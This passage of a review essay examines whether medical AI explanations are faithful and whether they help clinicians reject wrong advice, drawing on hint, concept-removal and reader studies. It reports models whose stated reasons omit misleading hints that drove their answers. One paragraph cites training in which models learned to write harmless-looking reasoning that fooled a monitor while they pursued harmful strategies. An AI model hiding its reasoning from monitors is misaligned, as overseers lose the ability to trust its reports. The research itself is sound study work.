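The blanking was also incomplete. When the researchers removed "recurrent bacterial infections" from the boy's case, the next sentence still said he had been in hospital several times because of his bacterial infections. The model still had almost all the same information, so an unchanged answer revealed little about whether it had used the infections. Afolabi and colleagues accept that their figure is a lower bound on how much the steps mattered.

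### Wrong hints

Another experiment added a line such as "Hint: the correct answer is B" to each question, naming a wrong option. ChatGPT chose that option in 74% of cases, Claude in 80% and Gemini in 85%. Accuracy fell from around 90% to between 13% and 26%.

ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their reasons, while Claude mentioned it about half the time. Claude followed the hint in 80% of cases whether it mentioned it or not, so mentioning the hint did not make it more accurate. But a reader who saw the mention could have given the answer less weight.

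These results are stronger evidence of unfaithfulness than those from the blanking experiment. The researchers knew what had changed most of the answers because they had added it themselves, but the rationales listed clinical findings instead.

A doctor would know about a wrong hint she typed herself, but she might not know about a wrong diagnosis that staff had copied from note to note in the patient's record. Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026), in *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, studied this kind of risk with 8,627 medical questions, adding either a bare assertion that a wrong option was correct or a made-up clinical claim supporting that option. They tested two models whose traces anyone can read, R1-14B and the larger gpt-oss-120b, and one commercial model, GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, is the newest model in any of these medical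 studies.

| | R1-14B | gpt-oss-120b | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the wrong option after a bare assertion | 73% | 62% | 49% |
| Chose it after a made-up clinical claim | 63% | 43% | 21% |
| Answer did not mention the assertion | 73% | 93% | 87% |
| Answer did not mention the made-up claim | 10% | 54% | 52% |

The last two rows come from a subset of 1,153 questions. GPT-5.4 was less affected than the smaller models, but it still chose the wrong option about half the time after a bare assertion, and its answers seldom mentioned the assertion. Attributing the assertion to an authority raised GPT-5.4's rate of choosing the wrong option by 71 percentage points, compared with 4 points when it was attributed to the patient.

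The traces mentioned the misleading text far more often than the answers did, in 81% to 98% of cases for the two models with readable traces. Linzmayer and Elhadad then gave a weaker model either the trace or the answer and asked it to flag decisions influenced by something other than the clinical evidence. At a threshold that falsely flagged 5% of clean cases, it caught 78% of the affected decisions from gpt-oss-120b's traces, but at most 32% from any model's answers. The researchers had written its instructions after studying the same data, so it would probably do worse on new cases. Even so, the comparison suggests that the answers, which clinicians see, are less informative than the traces.

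### A score for cited concepts

Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, turned the removal of evidence into a score. They put 150 MedQA questions to six models, and each model answered and listed the clinical concepts behind its answer. The researchers deleted one concept at a time from the question and asked again. The score is the share of cited concepts whose removal changes the answer:

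score = |{c ∈ C : A(q without c) ≠ A(q)}| / |C|

Here q is the question, A is the model's answer, C is the set of cited concepts and c is one of them. The vertical bars mean "the number of".

One question describes a newborn girl with a small jaw, a cleft palate and a single large vessel leaving her heart. Her mother had taken lithium during the pregnancy and had a history of alcohol use disorder. Asked what further tests would probably find, GPT-4o-mini chose a low level of parathyroid hormone, which occurs in DiGeorge syndrome, a genetic disorder. It cited five concepts:

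| Concept removed | Answer | How the score counts it |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal facial features | Unchanged | Unused |
| Heart defect | Changed | Necessary |
| Mother's substance use | Unchanged | Unused |
| DiGeorge syndrome | Changed | Necessary |
| Low parathyroid function | Changed | Necessary |

Three of the five removals changed the answer, so the score is 0.60. It is unclear what the researchers deleted for the last two rows. DiGeorge syndrome is the model's own diagnosis and does not appear in the case as the paper prints it, and low parathyroid hormone appears only as an answer option. The answer may have changed simply because the model was unsure. When the researchers reworded the same case three times without changing the facts, GPT-4o-mini gave a different answer to one version.

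Across all models and questions, only 23.3% of the cited concepts were necessary by this test. Correct answers had a lower average score than incorrect ones (0.212 against 0.398). Bolla and colleagues suggest that a model can reach a correct answer through a shortcut, such as a memorised pattern, and then add plausible clinical reasons.

There is a simpler explanation for at least part of the difference. A model is more likely to be wrong when it is unsure, and almost any change to the question may then tip it towards another answer. That would raise its score even if its reasons were no more faithful. The study's own results fit this explanation, because scores were lower where a model answered more consistently when asked the same question ten times (a correlation of −0.466). The size of the effect is easier to see model by model:

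| Model | Repeats that differed from the model's most common answer | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| MedGemma | 4% | 0.23 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 8% | 0.25 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8% | 0.33 |
| MiniMax | 9% | 0.13 |
| GLM-4.7 | 17% | 0.28 |
| OpenBioLLM | 27% | 0.28 |

OpenBioLLM changed its answer at least 27% of the time when researchers repeated a question unaltered. If the removal test used the same settings, its score of 0.28 is about what chance alone would produce. Chance explains much less of MedGemma's score. A better score would subtract these chance changes, and the share of necessary concepts might then be even lower than 23.3%.

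### When several findings point to the same diagnosis

A concept can influence an answer without being necessary to it. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024), a paper on interpreting neural networks, uses an example from the philosophy of causation. Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle at the same moment. Either rock alone would have broken the bottle, so someone who tested the rocks by removing one at a time would conclude that neither mattered. *Representation in large language models* (2025) makes the same point about experiments on a language model's internal activity, where such redundancy is common.

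Imagine a model that diagnoses pneumonia whenever a patient has at least two of three findings: fever, cough and a hazy patch on the X-ray. Another model ignores the findings and always answers "pneumonia". Both cite all three findings for a patient who has them all:

| Removed from the case | Model that needs two findings | Model that ignores the findings |
|---|---|---|
| Any one finding | Pneumonia | Pneumonia |
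| Any two findings | Another answer | Pneumonia |
| All three findings | Another answer | Pneumonia |

Both models score 0 out of 3 on the concept-removal test, although one model's reasons are faithful and the other's are invented. The only way to distinguish the two models is to remove findings together.

This weakness could account for a large part of the low scores. Exam writers often include several clues to the same diagnosis, as in the case of the boy with silver hair. MiniMax scored only 0.035 on questions that most models answered correctly, but 0.382 on the hardest ones. Bolla and colleagues think the models relied on shortcuts when the questions were easy. But a question may be easy because several findings point to the answer, and a model that used all of them would also score close to zero. Redundant clues may also help explain why pairs of models agreed on 81% of answers but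 shared only 9% of their cited concepts, since two models, like two doctors, can reach the same diagnosis from different findings.

The single-removal results cannot show how many of the other 76.7% of cited concepts were redundant and how many the models ignored. Some were probably neither. The mother's lithium use does not point to DiGeorge syndrome, but doctors associate it with a different heart defect, which another answer option described. A model might cite the lithium because it had considered and rejected that option, or only because lithium sounded relevant, and removing the lithium would leave the answer unchanged in both cases.

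A joint-removal test would delete all the cited concepts at once and compare the effect with that of deleting the same number of uncited findings. If deleting the cited concepts changed the answer much more often, the list as a whole would contain evidence the model had used. If the answer rarely changed, redundancy among the cited concepts could no longer explain the low scores. To find out which concepts mattered, researchers would also have to test smaller groups, and five concepts form 31 possible groups. Neither Bolla and colleagues nor Afolabi and colleagues ran such a test, though both recommend one.

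Even joint removal can fail if the model can infer the missing fact from the rest of the text. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) gives the example of a model that infers a person's race from their name after researchers delete the mention of race. It suggests that replacing a fact may work better than deleting it. In the pneumonia case, researchers could change the fever to a normal temperature, so the model would have no missing temperature to infer.

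### Changing the question or the chain

Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, changed facts in medical questions and examined both the models' written reasoning and their answers. In one question about the drug that prevents acute mountain sickness, they replaced "acute" with "chronic". Llama-3.1-8B still wrote about acute mountain sickness and gave the same answer. Across 11 models, when the researchers changed a patient's age or sex, reversed the severity of a condition or negated a finding, the written reasoning did not reflect the change and the answer stayed the same in 72.9% of cases.

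Two clinicians checked 197 of the altered questions and found the original answer still defensible in nearly all of them, so keeping it was usually reasonable. But a careful chain of thought would still have mentioned that the patient was now 80 instead of 8. Redundancy does not justify the omission, although a model might have taken the new age into account without writing it down.

Xu and colleagues also deleted, reordered or altered steps in the reasoning chains of 14 models and let the models continue to an answer. The typical change in accuracy was close to zero. Nine of the models did no better, on average, when they wrote out their reasoning than when they answered directly. The researchers call such chains "decorative" because they do not drive the answer. They distinguish this from unfaithfulness, which also requires the chain to misdescribe what did drive the answer. A decorative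 chain might still help a reader check the answer.

The original question was still available after the researchers altered the chain of thought, so a model could solve it again. Most of the models were small, and the most capable ones, such as GPT-4o, were already well behind GPT-5.4. Results on questions that a model can answer without written reasoning may not apply to harder questions.

### Whether a chain of thought is an explanation

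Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, argue that an unverified chain of thought is not enough to explain a model's answer. They set four conditions. The steps must matter to the answer, the answer must depend on the reasoning, and the chain must include every critical cause. The reasoning should also be sound, although they are less strict about this because a model may reason badly and report that reasoning accurately.

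Barez and colleagues give a reason to expect mismatches between a chain of thought and the model's reasoning. A language model carries out many calculations in parallel, while a chain of thought presents one step after another. When researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, they found that it combined a rough estimate with a separate calculation. But when asked how it had done the sum, the model described the school method of adding the digits and carrying the one. Barez and colleagues also classified 1,000 recent papers on chain-of-thought methods. Of the 35 in medicine, 14 relied on the chain of thought as a true account of the model's reasoning.

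Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that many of the experiments confuse an unfaithful chain of thought with an incomplete one. No short text can include everything that influenced an answer, so a chain that leaves out a hint may still be accurate about the rest. They took chains that had not mentioned a hint and replaced them with three dots. In many of their experiments, more than 20% of the answers then changed, so those chains had contributed to the answers.

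They also generated many responses to each question. With one model and a hint attributed to a professor, the chance that at least one of 16 responses mentioned the hint was close to 90%. If each response had only a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance of at least one mention in 16 would still be about 89%. The model could therefore mention the hint, but a doctor who read one response would usually not learn of it. For hints hidden in formatting or metadata, generating more responses hardly increased the chance of a mention.

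Zaman and Srivastava's better argument is their finding that a chain can carry a hint's influence without mentioning the hint. Linzmayer and Elhadad found something similar in medicine. They took 40 traces in which R1-14B had reached the wrong answer without mentioning the misleading text. They cut each trace at several points, attached the first part to a copy of the question without the misleading text, and let the model finish. When the misleading text had been a made-up clinical claim, the model typically needed about a third of the original trace to reach the wrong answer at least half the time. When it had been a bare assertion, the model needed nearly three quarters. The traces therefore influenced the answer, but a reader could not have seen from them where the error came from. The experiment used selected traces from one small model, so it does not show how common this is.

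The two sides are closer than their papers' titles suggest. Zaman and Srivastava do not claim that all chains are faithful. Barez and colleagues do not require a chain to include every calculation, and they accept that a chain may be a real part of the computation when the model cannot do a task without writing out the steps. The two sides disagree mainly about how much a missing hint proves. For a clinician, the omission matters even if the rest of the chain is accurate. If an old note in the record changed the diagnosis, she needs to know that more than she needs further detail about the symptoms.

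Training can make a model's chain of thought less transparent. Barez and colleagues cite an experiment by Baker and colleagues in which the training reward depended partly on a monitor that read this reasoning. The models learned to write harmless-looking reasoning while still carrying out harmful strategies.

Barez and colleagues argue that it is fair to ask more of software than of doctors, who also give reasons that are not their real ones. Their reasons are that people can cross-examine a doctor and check documents, that training can teach a model to hide its aims, and that researchers may inspect a model's internal activity in ways they may not inspect a person's mind. They admit that a textbook rationale can help a doctor verify a diagnosis even if the model reached it by matching the case to similar ones in its training data. Such a rationale is useful as a justification even if it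 is not a faithful explanation. But checking the stated reasons will not reveal any that the model left out.

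## Whether explanations help clinicians reject wrong advice

An explanation improves a radiologist's decisions only if it makes her more likely to change her mind when the software is right and less likely when it is wrong. To test this, researchers have to give clinicians both correct and incorrect advice and record how they respond to each.

In *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026) reviewed 45 studies in which at least 30 health professionals used AI advice. Only 13 analysed correct and incorrect advice separately.

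### Two rates behind one average

Imagine 100 films on which the radiologist and the software disagree and one of them is right. The software is right on 80 films and she is right on 20. She makes her final decisions first without a heat map and then, some months later, with one:

| | Without heat map | With heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts the software's correct diagnosis | 40 of 80 | 60 of 80 |
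| Keeps her own correct diagnosis | 16 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Correct in the end | 56 of 100 | 66 of 100 |

With the heat map, she makes ten more correct diagnoses, so it would look like a success in a study that reported only accuracy. But she now gives up 14 of her 20 correct diagnoses, compared with four before. She has become more willing to agree with the software, which raises her score only because the software is usually right. If it had been right on 50 of the 100 films, the same change in her behaviour would have lowered her score from 65 to about 53.

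Schemmer and colleagues proposed measuring the two kinds of decision separately. In plain terms, the rates are

adoption = wrong answers changed to the tool's correct answer / wrong answers given when the tool was right

resistance = correct answers kept / correct answers given when the tool was wrong

Low adoption means under-reliance on the tool, and low resistance means over-reliance. A doctor who always follows the tool's advice has 100% adoption and no resistance, while a doctor who never looks at it has the reverse. An explanation helps doctors tell good advice from bad if it raises one rate without lowering the other. In the imaginary example, adoption rose from 50% to 75%, but resistance fell from 80% to 30%.

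### Citations in the CORA study

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) measured both rates with a system called CORA. CORA searches dermatology guidelines and a textbook, gives the best-matching passages to a language model, and displays the model's answer with the passages it cited. The model in this study was Llama-4 Scout, which a hospital could run on its own computers. Forty-six doctors from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions on their own. They then saw CORA's answer, judged whether each cited passage supported it, and kept or changed their own.

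Average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Over 736 decisions, the doctors corrected 110 errors and abandoned 23 correct answers. From the published counts one can work out who was right before anyone changed an answer:

| | CORA right | CORA wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor right at first | 473 | 48 | 521 |
| Doctor wrong at first | 171 | 44 | 215 |
| Total | 644 | 92 | 736 |

The doctors adopted CORA's answer in 110 of the 171 cases (64.3%) where they were wrong and it was right. In the 48 cases where they were right and CORA was wrong, they kept their answer in 31 (64.6%) and gave it up in 17. They also gave up a correct answer in six cases where it matched CORA's.

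The doctors clearly did not follow CORA blindly. They scored 82.6% using their judgment, but copying all of CORA's answers would have scored 87.5%. Someone who always knew whether to believe CORA or the doctor would have scored 94%. Blind obedience would therefore look better than what these doctors did if accuracy were the only measure, and nobody would see how badly obedience could turn out with a worse tool.

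The rates changed a great deal with what the doctors thought of the citations:

| | At least one citation seemed supportive | No citation seemed supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted correct advice | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Resisted wrong advice | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

This is the same pattern as in the imaginary example. Doctors who thought a passage supported CORA's answer were much more likely to accept it, whether it was right or wrong.

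The counts for wrong advice are so small that if three more doctors had kept their answers, 34.8% would have become 47.8%. Chance still probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because the 95% confidence intervals (17% to 53%, and 79% to 100%) do not overlap.

A bigger problem is that the doctors themselves judged whether the citations were supportive, after seeing CORA's answer. Chanda and colleagues did not assign supportive and unsupportive citations at random, so a doctor who already half believed the answer may have read the passages more generously. Her belief would then explain both the rating and the switch. The researchers told the doctors, above every item, to judge the passages without considering whether the answer was correct, but the doctors may not have been able to do that. The study also cannot show whether citations lowered resistance overall, because no group saw CORA's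 answers without them.

The doctors had good reason to take the citations seriously, because CORA was right on 92.9% of the questions for which most raters found a supportive citation and on 65.8% of the others. But doctors also found a supportive citation in 23 of the 48 cases where they had been right and CORA was wrong. Chanda and colleagues suggest that a passage about the right disease or drug can look like proof even if it lacks the fact that would settle the question.

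The doctors also made the opposite mistake, rejecting correct answers from CORA when none of its citations seemed supportive. In the 75 such disagreements where either CORA or the doctor was right, CORA was right 50 times and the doctor 25 times. By not switching to CORA's answer, the doctors kept 23 correct answers but missed 33 corrections. They would have got more answers right by trusting CORA in all of these cases. That would be bad advice for a less accurate tool, and CORA's test was easy because the researchers used only questions for which its search had found enough material, which excluded more than half of the original set.

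### Heat maps and wrong advice

Most experiments with images have used heat maps. In *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations from imaging tools. In one of the better studies, by Jin and colleagues, 35 neurosurgeons graded brain tumours on 25 MRI scans. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with the software's prediction and 88.5% when they also saw a heat map.

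The last gain, of 0.8 percentage points, was not statistically significant. The neurosurgeons always saw the heat map last, so even a real gain might have come from looking at the scan again. When they changed a decision after seeing the heat map, the change was for the worse 31% of the time. The heat maps came from SmoothGrad. When Arun and colleagues compared methods on chest X-rays, SmoothGrad's maps differed most between two trainings of the same network.

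More explanation can also make clinicians less accurate. Rezaeian and colleagues gave 28 clinicians increasingly detailed software advice about breast cancer. The more detailed versions added a map of the tumour's location, and then the software's confidence in it. The clinicians were less accurate with these versions than with the simplest one, and found them harder to understand.

Neither result separates adoption from resistance. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues tested resistance more directly with 92 radiologists, who made 2,760 decisions about mammograms. Heat maps, with or without numerical descriptions of the finding, did not reduce the radiologists' reliance on wrong suggestions. The researchers designed these explanations by hand, so flaws in Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad cannot account for the failure. For the same reason, we cannot learn from the experiment how clinicians would respond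 to a map that revealed a real model's mistake, such as one that highlighted a label in the corner of the film.

For a heat map to help clinicians reject wrong advice, they would also have to look at it. Nagendran and colleagues tracked doctors' eyes and found that they paid no more attention to the explanations when the AI's advice was unsafe than when it was safe. A doctor who glances at every heat map in the same way is unlikely to notice an unusual one.

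Chanda and colleagues cite a radiology study in which heat maps led clinicians to defer to the AI faster, whether its diagnosis was correct or incorrect. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes an experiment at the European Institute of Oncology in Milan, in which six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms alone, with AI, and with AI and Grad-CAM maps. They often followed the software when it was wrong, but six readers are too few to show much about radiologists in general.

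Bergomi and colleagues asked ten clinicians to use explained predictions, some of them deliberately wrong, and the clinicians complied 86% of the time. Ud Din and colleagues describe this figure in one place as compliance with the wrong predictions and in another as compliance with predictions in general. The figure is alarming if it covers only the wrong predictions, but much of the compliance may have been justified if it covers all of them. Either way, the clinicians were given explained predictions, so the figure does not show that they would have complied less without the explanations.

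Carlile and colleagues (2020) gave 45 doctors in a real emergency department a tool that detected Covid-19 pneumonia on chest X-rays and displayed Grad-CAM maps. The model was accurate, but according to Ud Din and colleagues, the doctors did not change their diagnoses, so the tool neither misled nor helped them. In a more recent deployment, Liu and colleagues reported a significant improvement when clinicians at three centres used an explainable tool to grade narrowing of the carotid artery.

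### Explanations that a clinician can check

Results are better when an explanation points to something the clinician can look for herself. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023) describes a tool built to give precisely located explanations in dermatologists' terms. Clinicians trusted it more than ordinary AI and were more confident in their diagnoses, but their accuracy did not rise significantly. In a later eye-tracking study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024), 76 dermatologists were significantly more accurate with explanations than with predictions alone (p = 0.013). Experienced dermatologists gained about as much as the others.

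That is one of the clearer results in favour of explanations. But it is an average, which can rise because doctors accept more correct advice, as in the imaginary example, even if they reject wrong advice no more often than before.

In a study of brain scans, the largest benefit seems to have come from readers adopting correct advice. Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues (2024), in *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*, had 125 radiologists, other doctors and trainees look for bleeding on head CT scans. Each person reviewed 50 cases three times: without AI, with a prediction alone, and with a prediction and annotations on the scan. Rejecting correct advice harmed performance more than accepting wrong advice did. Annotations made readers less likely to reject correct advice and improved their performance, particularly on difficult cases with bleeding.

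Yesil (2026), in *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans*, summarises what appears to be the same trial, now published in *The Lancet Digital Health*. The software's advice was right in 80% of cases, so each reader received correct advice on 40 scans and wrong advice on 10. A reader who rejected a quarter of the correct advice and accepted half of the wrong advice would make ten errors by under-reliance and five by over-reliance, even though each piece of wrong advice was twice as likely to lead to an error as each piece of correct advice. Whether under-reliance does more harm than over-reliance therefore depends on how accurate the tool is, as well as on how people respond to it.

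According to Yesil, correct advice with annotations raised the odds of a correct diagnosis by a factor of 1.84 compared with no AI. This gain is useful, but it applies only to correct advice, so it doesn't show whether annotations help doctors reject false alarms.

Annotations might help clinicians reject wrong advice. If the software marks a spot as blood, a radiologist can look there and see whether she agrees. A Grad-CAM patch gives her less to check because it does not name a finding. The advantage may be greatest for people who know less about the task. Morton's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts* reports on an earlier experiment by Gaube's group in which annotations on chest X-rays significantly improved the performance of internal medicine and emergency doctors.

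### Written reasons and the reader's experience

In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 153 primary care doctors to four groups. Each doctor diagnosed skin conditions from 12 photographs. Every group saw the software's diagnosis and its confidence. One group saw nothing else, and each of the others also saw either a Grad-CAM map, similar images, or a written explanation by GPT-4V, a language model that can process images.

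Without AI, the doctors' first choice was correct only 11.5% of the time. The bare diagnosis raised this by 25.8 percentage points and the written explanation by 17.7. This difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.268), so the study does not show that explanations did harm, but they brought no visible gain in accuracy over the bare diagnosis. However, the doctors' confidence matched their accuracy better with written explanations than without AI.

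Wrong predictions hardly lowered the doctors' accuracy, whichever display they saw, and Xu and colleagues conclude that the doctors were resilient. The lead author told Zewe (*The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*) that a clinician "already has a diagnosis in mind" and so catches a bad explanation.

The evidence for that is weaker than it seems, because the doctors were right only 11.5% of the time without help and so had few correct answers to lose. Each saw an average of 2.5 photographs with a wrong prediction. At their unaided rate, all 153 doctors together would have diagnosed about 44 of those photographs correctly, or around 11 for each of the four displays. Even if they had accepted every wrong prediction, their average accuracy would have fallen only slightly.

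The experiment that Xu and colleagues ran with 623 members of the public had more room for harm. These participants had to distinguish melanoma from harmless moles, and were right 69.7% of the time on their own. The table gives the change in their accuracy, in percentage points:

| What they saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Grad-CAM map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
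| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Displays that helped more when the AI was right also did more harm when it was wrong, as one would expect if they mainly made people more willing to agree with it. The written explanations applied real diagnostic criteria, such as asymmetry, to moles that met them only partly, and a layperson could not tell that the criteria fitted badly. The explanations seldom described features that weren't there.

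Doctors should be better at noticing this, and some evidence supports the idea. Xu and colleagues also gave the doctors' task to 320 medical students, who relied on the AI more than the doctors did. Jackson and colleagues found two studies in which experts were less likely than non-experts to follow incorrect advice. But experienced doctors can still be misled. The doctors in the CORA study, most of whom had at least four years' experience after specialist training, gave up 15 of 23 correct answers when a wrong answer seemed to have a supporting citation. *Investigating physician trust in AI systems*, an account of earlier experiments, also concluded that doctors could not effectively filter out inaccurate advice.

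Xu and colleagues report that the people who deferred most to the AI were those who had done worst without it. They counted someone as deferential if every image that person got right was one the AI had also got right. A weak doctor who ignored the AI could easily fit that description, because she would probably have misread the few images that the AI got wrong. The link between deference and low skill is therefore partly a result of the definition.

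How an explanation is written may matter as much as whether one is given. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) compared formats for a language model's explanations in radiology. According to *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy*, a trade report on the study, doctors made the most accurate diagnoses and relied on the model more appropriately when it explained its reasoning step by step. They were more likely to follow wrong suggestions when it listed possible diagnoses, which is how doctors normally set out their own thinking.

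This result is encouraging for written reasons, whether or not they reflect how the model reached its diagnosis. Unlike a list that only ranks pneumonia first, a written reason gives the radiologist something to check. If the model mentions a hazy patch in the left lower lung and she finds none, she has grounds to reject the diagnosis.

### What the reviews add up to

Ud Din and colleagues counted how often explanations had a good effect, using only studies that measured the outcome explicitly:

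| Outcome | Studies | Positive | Mixed | No effect | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust or confidence | 33 | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Decisions or accuracy | 34 | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Safety | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Of the studies that measured trust, 73% found that explanations improved it, but only two of the six that tested safety found that explanations reduced the risk of clinicians accepting wrong predictions. Higher trust is not evidence of safety, because a clinician who trusts the software more will probably also accept more of its errors.

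Some of the studies behind the favorable results in the second row compared explained AI with no AI at all, so the benefit attributed to the explanation may have come from the prediction. Ud Din and colleagues list the neurosurgeons' improvement from 82.5% to 88.5% among the positive results, although nearly all of it came before anyone saw a heat map. Ten or fewer clinicians took part in 33 of the 51 studies, and the reviewers judged only eight studies to have a low risk of bias.

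Jackson and colleagues included only studies with at least 30 participants and found less favourable results. Of the 13 studies that measured how explanations affected performance, five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found that clinicians did worse. In three studies, explanations made wrong advice more persuasive. Two of those three also found an overall improvement, so in these studies explanations improved average performance but increased the harm from the tool's mistakes.

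In two other studies in the same review, however, clinicians trusted or understood the AI less when it explained incorrect advice, which is what a good explanation should achieve. Explanations can apparently expose a mistake sometimes, perhaps when the reasons are visibly absurd. But clinicians who trust the tool less may still follow its advice.

A third review, by Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, found 53 studies on explanations or on showing the AI's uncertainty. Thirty-eight reported better accuracy or easier interpretation, and 22 reported that some formats increased mental effort or over-reliance. These counts total 60, so at least seven studies must have reported both a benefit and a drawback.

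These counts don't measure how large the effects are, and a study of six readers counts as much as one of a hundred. They make it hard to maintain that explanations in general protect patients from a tool's errors, but they don't show that explanations in general are harmful. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues tested explanations based on prototypes for estimating the age of a fetus and reported that clinicians varied in their trust, reliance and performance.

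### Designs meant to slow acceptance

Both positive safety results in Ud Din and colleagues' table came from designs that Cabitza and colleagues created to make clinicians think before agreeing. In the first, which they call "frictional AI", 16 clinicians saw similar past cases instead of a heat map and had to draw their own conclusions from the comparison. Accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%, and specialists gained the most.

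In the second design, called "judicial", the software presents evidence for and against a diagnosis, as opposing lawyers would. For the radiologist's patient, it might set the hazy patch and the fever against signs that part of the lung has collapsed instead. Ten clinicians were more accurate with this design than with a single prediction, and their trust better matched whether the software was right.

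Both rest on the sensible idea that a clinician who has to compare alternatives is less likely to accept the first one she reads. But the evidence comes from one research group and 26 clinicians, and a gain of 2.1 points in average accuracy does not by itself show that clinicians got better at rejecting wrong advice.

Ud Din and colleagues suggest that explanations using examples are generally more promising than heat maps. Their strongest evidence is an experiment by Mertes and colleagues, in which 118 people preferred counterfactual images to heat maps and reported more trust and understanding. Those people were not medical experts, and their satisfaction doesn't show that the images help people catch errors. In a study by Gallée and colleagues, prototypes and scores for named features made six clinicians more confident in both right and wrong predictions. Ud Din and colleagues discuss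 that study alongside heat maps, though they classify prototypes as examples. In Xu and colleagues' experiment with members of the public, similar images were slightly more harmful than Grad-CAM heat maps when the AI was wrong.

A simpler measure is to hide the AI's advice until the clinician has committed to a diagnosis. Xu and colleagues recommend this because more people deferred completely when they saw the AI's suggestion first. Among doctors given written explanations, the share who did so was 19 percentage points higher when the suggestion came first. But the researchers split 153 doctors into eight groups of about 19, so this difference amounts to three or four people. The order made no difference to the final accuracy of the doctors or the public.

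In the CORA study, doctors always answered first and had to judge every cited passage before they could change their answer. They still gave up about a third of their correct answers when CORA was wrong. These precautions may have prevented a worse result, but the study had no group without them for comparison.

Software can also warn clinicians when its advice is doubtful. Jackson and colleagues describe one study in which showing the AI's certainty improved diagnoses overall but made them worse when that certainty was high. In another, explanations of uncertain advice helped experts but not non-experts. The usefulness of such warnings depends on calibration, which is how closely the reported certainty matches the software's accuracy. If the software is right only 70% of the time when it reports 95% certainty, displaying that figure will make its errors more convincing.

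For systems with citations, Chanda and colleagues propose telling the doctor when the search found little relevant material, and labelling whether a passage proves the answer or is only about the same subject. Nobody yet knows whether software can apply that label reliably, or whether doctors would heed it. Their own study could not show how much of the doctors' lost resistance to wrong answers was due to the citations, so they also describe an experiment that could. It would randomly assign doctors to see right or wrong answers with passages that support them, passages that only match the topic, passages that contradict them, or no passages.

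## What clinicians ask for and what moves their trust

Clinicians may want explanations even if explanations do not help them reject wrong advice. Their wishes matter because a hospital gains nothing from a tool its staff ignore. But a radiologist might ask for a heat map, trust the software mainly because her colleagues use it, and misread the heat map. Asking her what she wants would reveal only that she wants the heat map. Researchers would also have to vary what they tell her about the software to see what changes her trust, and test whether she understands the heat map.

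### Requests for reasons and for evidence

For *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* (2026), Darla, Miltz and colleagues surveyed 57 clinicians at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, most of them in intensive care. All 57 rated transparency as important or very important. While 79% agreed that understanding AI outputs increases trust, only 47% agreed that AI provides reliable insights. Darla and colleagues interpret this 32-percentage-point gap as suggesting that trust depends on transparency rather than assumed reliability.

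The two figures cannot support that conclusion, because one is about what would raise trust and the other is about how good AI is now. A doctor could think that today's tools are unreliable and that both explanations and good test results would make her trust them more. The clinicians rated eight statements about AI, none of which was about test results. When they rated what mattered in introducing a tool, 88% gave high importance to positive patient outcomes, which only a study can demonstrate. Most of the 57 clinicians had never used AI in their clinical work.

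Eleven clinicians compared mock alerts about which intravenous fluid to give a patient with an infection. Seven preferred a full explanation with a link to the study evidence over a short recommendation, and two wanted a short message with the link. Because the longer alert gave both reasons and evidence, it is unclear which of them made it popular. One emergency physician wanted both, and would not trust a tool that made no logical sense or one that "doesn't have robust data behind it".

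Eight of the 11 preferred an alert that did not mention AI, partly because they were tired of the term. This is hard to reconcile with the unanimous support for transparency, because a hospital that followed both preferences would explain its recommendations in detail without telling staff that AI produced them.

In *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2025) distinguish between intrinsic and extrinsic trust, which fits the dispute between explanation and validation. Intrinsic trust comes from seeing that a model's reasoning matches one's own expectations, and extrinsic trust comes from the model's past performance or from evaluations of it. They interviewed psychologists at a Danish online clinic who were trying out a model on invented patient records. The model used a patient's questionnaires to estimate which of four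 treatments, such as those for depression or panic disorder, was suitable.

The psychologists liked seeing which answers counted for and against each prediction, because they reasoned in a similar way. They also liked plots of the model's uncertainty. They asked for continuing evaluation data as well, though they did not have to choose between that and explanations. But they would rely on the model only for low-risk work, such as preparing for a patient interview.

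### When the tool and the clinician disagree

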